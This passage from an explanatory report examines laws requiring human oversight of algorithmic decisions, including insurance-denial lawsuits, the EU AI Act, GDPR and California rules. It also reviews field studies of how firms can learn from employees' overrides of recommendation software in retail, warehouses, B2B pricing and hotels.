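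Two other insurers, Humana and Cigna, face related suits. The Humana suit also concerns nH Predict, and its *Scheduling Order* (2026) schedules arguments over class certification until April 2027. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the complaint against Cigna alleges that a system called PxDx let doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second. If that is true, the doctors had the authority to disagree with the system but no time to judge whether they should. Cigna is contesting the case, and a *Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 15 October 2026 to request class certification.

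### What the law requires

The claims that survived in Minnesota depend on whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. They don't depend on any law about AI, so any firm that tells customers a person decides their case could face a similar claim.

Laws that specifically require human involvement mostly cover decisions that seriously affect individuals. Routine stock orders and most prices, including Zara's markdowns and Zalando's discounts, fall outside all of the rules below.

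The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest duties to uses it classes as high-risk. These include screening job applicants, deciding on promotion or dismissal, monitoring employees' performance, assessing consumers' credit, and setting prices for life and health insurance. There are some exceptions for minor supporting tasks. Under Article 14, high-risk systems must be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse their output. Article 26 requires firms using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law.

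Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The standard example is refusing a consumer loan. A personalised price would count only in an extreme case, such as when it shut someone out of an important service. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law, but people usually still have the right to have a person intervene.

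In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for firms to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off each decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency, which argued that it only calculated a score and the bank made the decision on the loan. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had noted that banks refused the loan almost every time the score was poor. A high rate of agreement with the algorithm doesn't prove that employees fail to think, but after this judgment a firm should be able to show what else they considered.

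Under the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. When judging whether human involvement is meaningful, a firm must consider how much the decision relies on profiling, the automated analysis of someone's personal characteristics or behaviour. The Act allows firms to make more kinds of solely automated decisions than the EU's rule does, but for significant ones they must tell people, let them contest the result and provide human intervention.

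California's privacy regulations are more specific about what the human reviewer has to do. They cover decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare in which technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Without such a reviewer, the firm must give people notice, explanations and, with exceptions, a way to opt out. Firms already using these systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

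Governor Gavin Newsom cited these regulations, then still to come, when he vetoed a broad bill on AI in employment in October 2025, as reported by Elletson (2025), in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*. On 30 September 2026 he signed a narrower one, SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act. It forbids employers to discipline or dismiss anyone on the basis of an automated system alone. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026), an employer that relies "primarily" on such a system needs a person to corroborate the decision, and must tell the employee. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027. (A second National Law Review article gives 1 January, but TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) also gives the July date.)

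Accounts differ on what reviewers must do to corroborate a system's output. TechRadar says they must provide their own evidence, whereas National Law Review says they may use either the information behind the output or other material, such as personnel files and interviews. The second standard is less demanding because it allows reviewers to rely on the system's data alone, in which case they may repeat its mistake.

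SB 947 could also protect employees who override software. The law's definition of an automated decision system, quoted in National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills*, includes data analytics that produce a score used to assist human decisions. A program that scores managers on how closely they follow recommendations may well qualify. If a firm wanted to dismiss a manager mainly because of a low score, a person would first have to check it. If the reviewer found that the manager had been correcting a faulty stock record all month, the score would be misleading and the firm couldn't use it. The law doesn't appear to ban adherence targets.

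| Rule | Business decisions it reaches | What it asks of the person | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Hiring and managing staff, consumer credit, life and health insurance | Understand the output and be able to reject it, with training, authority and support | From 2 December 2027 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with serious effects on a person | Intervene when someone contests a permitted automated decision | Already in force |
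| UK data law | Similar to the GDPR | Be meaningfully involved, or intervene afterwards | Already in force |
| California privacy regulations | Lending, housing, education, employment, healthcare | Interpret the output, weigh other information, be able to change the decision | By 1 January 2027 for existing systems |
| California SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal | Corroborate the output | From 1 July 2027 |

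Industry-specific rules can go further. California's AB 1979, for example, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

### A test of real authority

California's privacy regulations come closest to a practical test, but they don't cover how much time a reviewer has or what happens to her if she disagrees. An employee can stop a bad recommendation only if she notices it, has the power to change the result and is willing to use that power. To notice it, she needs information, competence and time. Her willingness depends on the consequences she would face for overriding.

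| Condition | What the firm should ask | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Can she learn anything that would show the recommendation is wrong? | She sees only the output, or only the data behind it |
| Competence | Can she tell good recommendations from bad ones? | She changes planted good and bad recommendations equally often |
| Time | Do her cases, multiplied by the time a proper check takes, fit into her day? | She approves cases faster than anyone could read them |
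| Power | Does her decision take effect? | A supervisor or the system usually reverses it |
| No penalty for reasonable use | Does an override she can justify hurt her pay, ranking or job? | Her bonus or appraisal depends on adherence |

An override is reasonable if it made sense given what the employee knew at the time. The manager who ordered 60 cases for a match that rain then cancelled used her authority reasonably, and penalising her would teach her to order 40 next time. A firm can still measure results over many decisions or limit overrides that lose money, as long as the law doesn't require a person to have the final say.

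By UnitedHealth's account, its coordinators would meet most of these conditions when they approve care, because they are trained, they work directly with patients, and their approvals count. The allegation concerns the last condition, so the pay and discipline records matter more than the written procedure. A firm that wants to check itself can use the same kinds of records to see whether anyone has missed a bonus, dropped in a ranking or received a warning because of overrides, and then ask whether those overrides were reasonable.

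### Green's objection to oversight rules

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green thinks that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight they require, so the policies make faulty algorithms seem legitimate. An agency can answer every criticism of its software by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and when something goes wrong, that person takes the blame instead of the agency or the supplier.

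The opposite seems to happen among the judges Albright studied, where the algorithm's designers take some of the blame from the decision-maker. Both can happen in the same firm. An employee who follows the software may escape her supervisor's criticism, while the firm tells customers and regulators that the decision was hers.

Green would require institutions to justify using an algorithm at all before they adopt it, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. He also wants public agencies to get democratic approval. He was writing about government, where people usually can't take their case elsewhere, but a rejected job applicant or a patient in a nursing facility may have little more choice.

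Defenders of oversight can reply that it sometimes works, as it seems to have with the child welfare hotline staff. A law can also require both oversight and a reliable system. The AI Act, for instance, sets separate requirements for accuracy and risk management, so a firm can't comply just by adding a reviewer.

This reply is a sound argument against abolishing oversight, but it doesn't address Green's point about evidence. Most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study seem to have done worse than the algorithm, despite their training and legal authority. So a firm that relies on staff to make a risky system safe should first measure how many of the system's errors they catch, for example by planting some. If they catch few, the firm should assume that nobody is checking the system when it decides whether to use it.

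## Collecting staff feedback and using it to improve the model

A store manager who corrects a bad order recommended by the software fixes the problem for only one day. Unless somebody also changes the software, she will have to make the same correction next time, and a manager at another store may miss the error. Staff can help a firm improve its recommendations in four ways.

| Channel | What staff contribute | What the firm does with it |
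|---|---|---|
| Information in advance | A fact or forecast, before the software calculates | Feeds it into that recommendation |
| Logged overrides | Nothing beyond their ordinary decisions | Looks for patterns and adjusts the model |
| Fault reports | A description of what went wrong and why | Corrects the data, the model or its goal |
| Taking part in design | Views on what the tool should do and how it fits their work | Changes the tool before or while introducing it |

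Feedback can make staff more willing to follow the software, and it can lead to better decisions. A firm has to measure these two effects separately, because staff would nearly always follow a model that copied what they were going to do anyway, but their decisions would not improve.

### Information supplied in advance

*When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* (Kawaguchi, 2019) reports a field experiment at a company that runs drinks vending machines around Tokyo. Every week, an algorithm recommended which products each machine should stock, then used that week's sales to update its estimates. In one version, workers predicted how well new products would sell, and the algorithm used their predictions as its starting values, according to a summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2022).

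The starting estimate matters less as sales data come in. Suppose the algorithm gives a worker's prediction the same weight as two weeks of sales. She predicts 30 cans a week, but the machine sells 20. After four weeks the estimate is (2 × 30 + 4 × 20)/6, or about 23, and after 20 weeks it is about 21. A prediction that is too high therefore does little lasting harm, but one that is too low can do more, because if the algorithm never stocks the drink, there will be no sales to correct the estimate. A firm that uses such predictions should occasionally stock products its staff expect to fail.

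On average, the workers were reluctant to follow the advice, and they said the main reason was the extra work. High performers were more likely than others to ignore it. When the algorithm used workers' own predictions, workers became somewhat more willing to follow its advice, and high performers became more likely than others to do so.

The trial didn't raise revenue, although simulations had suggested the algorithm could. A later summary, HKUST (2023), attributes this to workers not following the advice and reports that using their forecasts raised adherence only slightly. Some of that increase may have come from recommendations being closer to what workers would have chosen anyway.

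The trial is less useful for predicting which workers will respond, because many of the relevant comparisons aren't based on random assignment. Accounts of these comparisons also conflict. Kawaguchi's 2019 abstract associates more volatile sales with higher adherence, but the 2023 summary associates them with lower adherence.

### Asking only for what the software lacks

Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, recommend asking employees how much the software should change its forecast to allow for information it doesn't have, rather than asking for their own forecast. They call the answer a *private information adjustment*. For example, head office could ask a store manager how many cases of water to add to or subtract from the software's forecast for Saturday, instead of how many cases customers will want.

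To make a full forecast, the manager has to estimate demand on an ordinary Saturday, which the software already does more consistently. Her forecast of 60 therefore mixes what she knows about the football match with random errors in everything else, and head office can't separate the two.

Suppose events unknown to the software typically move demand by 10 cases, and the manager's typical error is 4 cases in judging their effect and 8 in judging ordinary demand. If *V* is the variance of the missing information and *E* is the variance of the random error in her answer, head office should give her answer a weight of *V*/(*V* + *E*), which leaves an error variance of *VE*/(*V* + *E*).

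| What head office adds to the software's forecast | Variance of random error, *E* | Weight | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 10 cases |
| The difference between her full forecast and the software's | 8² + 4² = 80 | 0.56 | 6.7 cases |
| Her adjustment for what the software lacks | 4² = 16 | 0.86 | 3.7 cases |

(The example assumes that her two errors are unrelated to each other and to the missing information.)

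Asking for an adjustment has no advantage if the employee judges ordinary demand with perfect consistency, and the advantage shrinks as she gets worse at judging the effect of the match. Ibrahim and colleagues proved both results for their own models and found support for them in experiments with students and online workers. These participants weren't forecasting for customers they knew, so a firm should try both questions on its own staff.

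Staff can answer the adjustment question only if they know what the forecast already includes. If the forecast accounts for hot weather and the manager adds ten cases because of the heat, the order counts the heat twice. The screen could list the main factors in the forecast, such as the weather and current promotions, and prompt staff to add anything missing.

Employees may also exaggerate once they realise that their answers get only partial weight. Suppose the manager wants 20 more cases, but the system adds only half of what she enters, so she enters 40. When head office next calculates the weight from past results, each case she enters corresponds to half as much extra demand as before, so head office cuts the weight to a quarter. She then enters 80 to get the same 20 cases. Asking for facts reduces this problem, because a fact such as "the match has moved to Saturday" is harder to exaggerate,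 and head office can check it.

### Learning from logged overrides

Logging overrides takes no extra staff time, but the firm has to decide what the model should learn from them. If it trains the model to predict the manager's final orders, the model will learn her mistakes too. Suppose customers want 40 cases on an ordinary Saturday, but she always orders ten extra for fear of running out. A model trained on her orders will recommend 50. If she adds ten again, the next version will recommend 60. The model should instead learn to predict what customers wanted, with her figure as one possible input.

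*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) offers a way to check whether a manager's requests are useful. The firm groups cases that look the same to the software, such as Saturdays in the same season with the same weather and promotions. If, within a group, the manager asked for more water on the days when customers wanted more, she was using information that the software lacked, and the firm can use her input for days of that kind. If her figures had nothing to do with demand, the firm can ignore them for those days.

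Sometimes it is useful to predict what staff will do, even when they are wrong. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, studied Alibaba's warehouses, where software tells packers which box to use and how to fill it. Packers departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages. Some knew that certain items fold or compress, which the software ignored, as Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) explain in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*. Others found the instructions difficult or didn't want to follow them exactly, so they took a larger box, which used more material and took longer.

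The researchers trained a model to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, then changed the software's instructions for those packages in advance. They tested the new software for two weeks in August and September 2018, with 757 workers and 782,360 packages, according to the Kellogg School of Management's abstract of the study. Alibaba randomly assigned orders to the old or new software.

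For the targeted packages, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. (The Kellogg abstract gives 30.1% and 24.5% for the share.) The drop in switching is weak evidence of better decisions, because workers have less reason to switch when the software recommends a larger box to begin with, even if the package ends up in the same box as before. Packing time is a better measure because it shows the work got faster, though it leaves out the cost of the cardboard. The algorithm could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year, according to a projection on Olin Blog, from the business school at Washington University in St. Louis.

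Accommodating workers makes sense when an instruction is too awkward to carry out. But when packers knew that an item could be folded, it would be better to add that fact to the software's data, much as researchers turned supermarket managers' changes to deliveries into a rule.

### Imitating a salesperson

A model that imitates an employee can sometimes outperform that employee, even though it copies some of the employee's mistakes. Karlinsky Shichor (2018), in *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing*, tested this at a company that sells aluminium to other businesses, where salespeople set the price of each quote. She built a model of each salesperson from past prices, estimating how much weight that person gave to facts such as the cost of the metal, the size of the order and the client's identity. The model then applied those weights to new quotes, a method researchers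 call *judgmental bootstrapping*.

A model that copies a salesperson's usual pricing can do better than she does because people are inconsistent. She may depart from her usual pricing because she knows something about the client, or for no good reason. The model removes both kinds of departure. Suppose the useful ones typically change her profit margin by 3 percentage points and the random ones by 4. If her usual pricing is otherwise right, the model will typically be off by 3 points and she will be off by 4. If her usual pricing is 5 points too low, the model copies that error. The model is still better, but both are then badly wrong, since it is off by √(5² + 3²), or 5.8 points, and she is off by √(5² + 4²), or 6.4.

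The trial lasted eight business days and covered more than 2,000 quotes with 4,243 product lines. Salespeople entered their own price first. For a random selection of quotes, they then saw the price from their own model and could adopt it fully, partly or not at all.

Salespeople in the trial changed relatively few prices in response to the recommendations, but average gross profit per line was $9.53 higher for quotes with a recommendation. Karlinsky Shichor puts the potential gain at more than $1.3 million a year, an estimate that extrapolates from eight days and appears to assume that every line would get a recommendation. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer later presented the same approach in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*.

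The thesis also simulates letting the models set prices by themselves. Expected profit was 5.3% higher than with the salespeople's prices. It was 6.8% higher when the system chose between the salesperson's price and her model's price, using the gap between them as a sign that she knew something the model didn't. Salespeople did better than the models with uncommon products and unfamiliar clients, which resembles Kesavan and Kushwaha's finding on new car parts. These percentages are less certain than the trial's results because they rely on estimates of which prices clients would have accepted.

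### When hotel managers don't respond

An override log can also mislead a firm because an unchanged price doesn't always reflect a decision. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied nine hotels that received price recommendations from an outside company. Managers changed the price of a given room and arrival date about once a month, while the recommendation changed roughly four times as often.

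When managers changed a price, they copied the recommendation 84% of the time. Copying took one click, but entering a different price meant opening other screens. If a manager leaves a room at €100 after the software recommends €110, the model shouldn't automatically count her inaction as disagreement.

Garcia and colleagues argue that this inertia gives the software's designers a reason to exaggerate its recommendations. A larger recommended change is more likely to get the manager's attention, and the designers benefit when hotels earn more. The researchers estimate that the recommended changes were about 1.2 times as large as the software's own information implied. If that information implied a rise from €100 to €110, the software would recommend €112. The estimate comes from a mathematical model fitted to the managers' behaviour and would be too high or too low if managers had other reasons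 for their choices.

Exaggeration also makes overrides harder to interpret. When managers entered their own prices, a 1% change in the recommended price was associated with only a 0.72% change in the price they set. Some of that gap probably reflects what managers knew, and some reflects how much they discounted the recommendation because it was exaggerated. If the company adjusted its estimate of demand every time a manager chose a smaller increase than recommended, it would partly be reacting to its own exaggeration.

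In the researchers' simulations, managers' decisions reduced the losses from wrong prices by only 1 to 2% compared with never changing prices. Letting the software set prices would have reduced those losses by 4 to 36%, depending on the hotel. About 80% of the extra gain came from changing prices more often. This supports automating good price changes, but full automation would discard the managers' private information, which the researchers think can be very precise. Some pricing companies compromise by letting the software change prices within an agreed range and requiring approval for changes outside it.

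Slow responses to recommendations can also provide useful data. *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations* (2022) uses them to estimate how demand depends on price. If a manager takes a week to raise a room's price from €100 to the recommended €110, the hotel sees how many people book at €100 under conditions in which the software would have charged more. This helps as long as the delay is unrelated to demand. If she delays because she has heard that a conference is moving elsewhere, the estimate will be biased.

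### Designing recommendations for partial adherence

A firm can also use its log to estimate how often staff follow recommendations, and choose recommendations that still work when staff follow only some of them. This matters most when one decision depends on another.

Suppose a store manager's usual routine earns €100 a week on a product. The software finds a plan worth €120, which is to skip Monday's delivery and order double on Wednesday. If she skips Monday but orders the usual amount on Wednesday, the shelf empties and she earns only €20. If she takes Monday's delivery and then orders double, she has too much stock and earns €80. If she follows each recommendation with probability θ, regardless of what she did with the other, average profit is

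120θ² + 20θ(1 − θ) + 80θ(1 − θ) + 100(1 − θ)² = 100 − 100θ + 120θ².

The ambitious plan earns about €107 on average at 90% adherence but only about €97 at 80%, which is worse than if the software had recommended nothing. A more modest plan might keep Monday's delivery and change only Wednesday's order, earning €105 when she follows it and €100 when she doesn't. At 80% adherence, it earns €104 on average. The ambitious plan is better only if she follows more than 87.5% of recommendations.

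Grand-Clément and Pauphilet provide a general method for finding plans that account for partial adherence. They treat the employee's behavior as a mixture of the recommended policy, with weight θ, and her usual policy, with weight 1 − θ. The software searches for the recommendations that make this mixture perform best. They also prove that even rare departures from a plan designed for full adherence can make results far worse than either the plan or the old routine alone.

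Their evidence comes from proofs and simulations, so it doesn't show how much a real firm would gain. The basic model also uses a single adherence rate and doesn't account for why staff depart from the advice. The manager who ignores Wednesday's recommendation because of the football match may be improving the plan. If the firm switches permanently to modest recommendations, it won't find out whether she would have followed the better plan if someone had explained it. Still, a firm can easily run its own simulation with 80% adherence before introducing a new tool. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, likewise criticise designers for concentrating on predicting outcomes without modelling how their algorithms affect people's decisions.

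### Fault reports and reason codes

Some problems are hard to identify from overrides alone. If the stock record still includes 30 stolen cases, the log will show that a manager raises the same order every week, but not why. She can explain the cause in a fault report. Many systems also ask for a *reason code*, a short explanation chosen from a list, because codes are easier to count than written comments.

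Reason codes are useful only if staff choose them carefully. Suppose 20 of 100 overrides respond to local events and earn €10 each, while the other 80 lose €2.50 each. If staff code accurately, the "local event" code will cover 20 overrides worth an average of €10. If they pick one of five codes at random half the time, it will cover 12 real local events and eight other overrides, worth an average of €5. If "local event" is at the top of the list and hurried staff pick the top item half the time, it will cover all 20 real events and 40 other overrides, worth an average of €1.67. Head office might then stop allowing overrides for local events, although they are the only ones that make money.

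A firm can check whether staff read the list of override reasons by changing its order at random. If staff choose "local event" much more often when it is at the top, many of them aren't reading the list. The firm can also check some reasons against other records, such as the local fixture list.

Employees may give better explanations for overrides if they are asked for fewer. *When AI Becomes Extra Work* (2026) describes hospital staff who can face dozens of alerts per shift and have to document many of them whether or not the alerts matter, and argues that this moves the burden instead of reducing it. If every override requires a form but accepting takes one click, some employees will accept recommendations they think are wrong. A firm could instead ask for reasons only for large overrides and a random sample of small ones.

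Staff also stop reporting faults if nobody acts on them. Suppose correcting the water order by hand takes the manager a minute a week, and reporting the stolen stock takes five minutes. With 40 weeks left in the year, a report saves her 40 minutes if it leads to a fix. If there is a 50% chance of that, reporting is worth her time. If the chance is 5%, she can expect to save only two minutes, so she will keep correcting the order herself. Head office may then see fewer reports and conclude that the software has improved. Someone should therefore be responsible for answering each report, even if only to say that the firm won't make the change, and for tracking how many reports lead to fixes.

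### Involving staff in the design

Staff can prevent some of these problems by helping design the tool. In *AI on the front lines*, Kellogg, Sendak and Balu (2022) found that the people who sponsor AI projects often want different things from the people who have to use the tools. The researchers observed 15 decision support tools over five years at Duke Health, an American hospital system, and collected information from managers, users and developers.

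The leaders of an intensive care unit wanted to reduce overcrowding, so developers built software to identify heart attack patients who could safely go elsewhere. The tool failed within three weeks. Emergency room staff had to enter the data in a system outside their normal routine, although it was the intensive care unit that stood to benefit. They objected to the extra work and to outsiders who they felt didn't understand their department. The developers might have learned this in an afternoon if they had asked emergency room staff at the start.

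The Duke study is good evidence about why staff resist a tool, but it can't show how much involving them helps, because nobody randomly chose which projects would involve staff. The tools and departments differed, and a manager who consults staff may also provide better training or choose easier problems. Even when staff adopt a tool, patients may not get better care.

In early 2022, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed more than 5,000 workers and 2,000 employers in manufacturing and finance in seven countries. The OECD's *The impact of AI on the workplace* reports that consulting workers is associated with better outcomes for them. According to Statista's *Share of employers that have consulted workers on AI*, positive views of AI's effect on performance and working conditions were more common where firms had consulted workers, by up to 18 percentage points in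 finance and 19 in manufacturing.

These surveys can't show that consultation causes better outcomes either. Firms that consult their workers may already treat them better, and workers may be more willing to accept consultation about a tool they expect to like. Consultation could also make people feel better about AI without changing how it works. The surveys record opinions about performance rather than measuring it. The OECD's slides from September 2025 nevertheless present better outcomes as a reason to consult workers. Its other evidence has the same limitation, since Cazes associates workers' representation with better conditions in European firms that adopt AI, but uses data from a single point in time. The OECD repeated its surveys in 2026 with more than 8,000 employers and 22,000 workers, but a larger sample doesn't remove these differences between firms.

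A working paper by MIT researchers, cited by MIT News, found that the most successful deployments of generative AI consistently involved frontline workers from the earliest stages. This is weak evidence that involving them helps unless unsuccessful projects did so less often. In The People Space's *What Starbucks’ AI retreat tells HR about the frontline workforce*, a consultant draws a similar lesson from Starbucks' decision to abandon AI stock counting, but one failure can have many causes.

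Involving staff is still sensible because it costs little compared with building a tool nobody can use. A chain with many shops could measure the benefit by developing the tool with staff from a random half of its regions and giving the other half a version designed at head office. It could then compare the two groups' profits and how often staff follow the recommendations.

### From one override to a tested change

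When the store manager raises her water order from 40 cases to 60, she enters "football match moved to Saturday" as the reason. On Monday, the log lists 58 cases sold. An analyst replies that week to confirm the date of the match and ask when she heard about the change.

One good override isn't enough to justify a new model, so the analyst collects records of past matches near the chain's shops and compares demand on those days with the software's forecasts, handling sold-out days separately. She also has to use the fixture list as it stood when each order went out, because using the final list would make the new model seem to predict matches that nobody knew about at the time.

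Suppose customers wanted an average of 15 more cases than forecast on match days. The analyst builds a new version of the model that includes the fixture list, trains it on earlier seasons, and tests it on the latest one. She checks that it hasn't become less accurate on ordinary Saturdays, and she compares it with a simple rule that adds 15 cases to the old forecast whenever there is a match. If the new model is no better than the rule, the chain should use the rule.

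The next step is a trial in the shops. The system picks at random which version makes the recommendation on each of 200 match days across several shops, with 100 for each version. Managers can still override both. The first manager's override value was €52, but if managers already correct about half of these orders themselves, the new version might add only €26 per match day. If daily profit on water has a standard deviation of €40, the difference between the two versions has a standard error of

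40 × √(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ €5.70,

so the trial is large enough to detect a gain of that size.

Adherence will probably rise too, but the chain should base its decision on profit. Kawaguchi's vending machine trial raised adherence a little without raising revenue, while salespeople in the aluminium trial earned more despite ignoring most of the advice. More recent workplace trials don't fill the gap in evidence on changes based on staff feedback. Alibaba's two customer-service trials in 2024, for example, measured customer ratings and repeat contacts but tested only the AI tools themselves.

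If the new version earns more, the analyst tells the manager that her report led to the change. The manager still needs the right to override the software. If rain cancels a Saturday match after the last update to the fixture list, the software will recommend 60 cases, and she will have to cut the order to 40.
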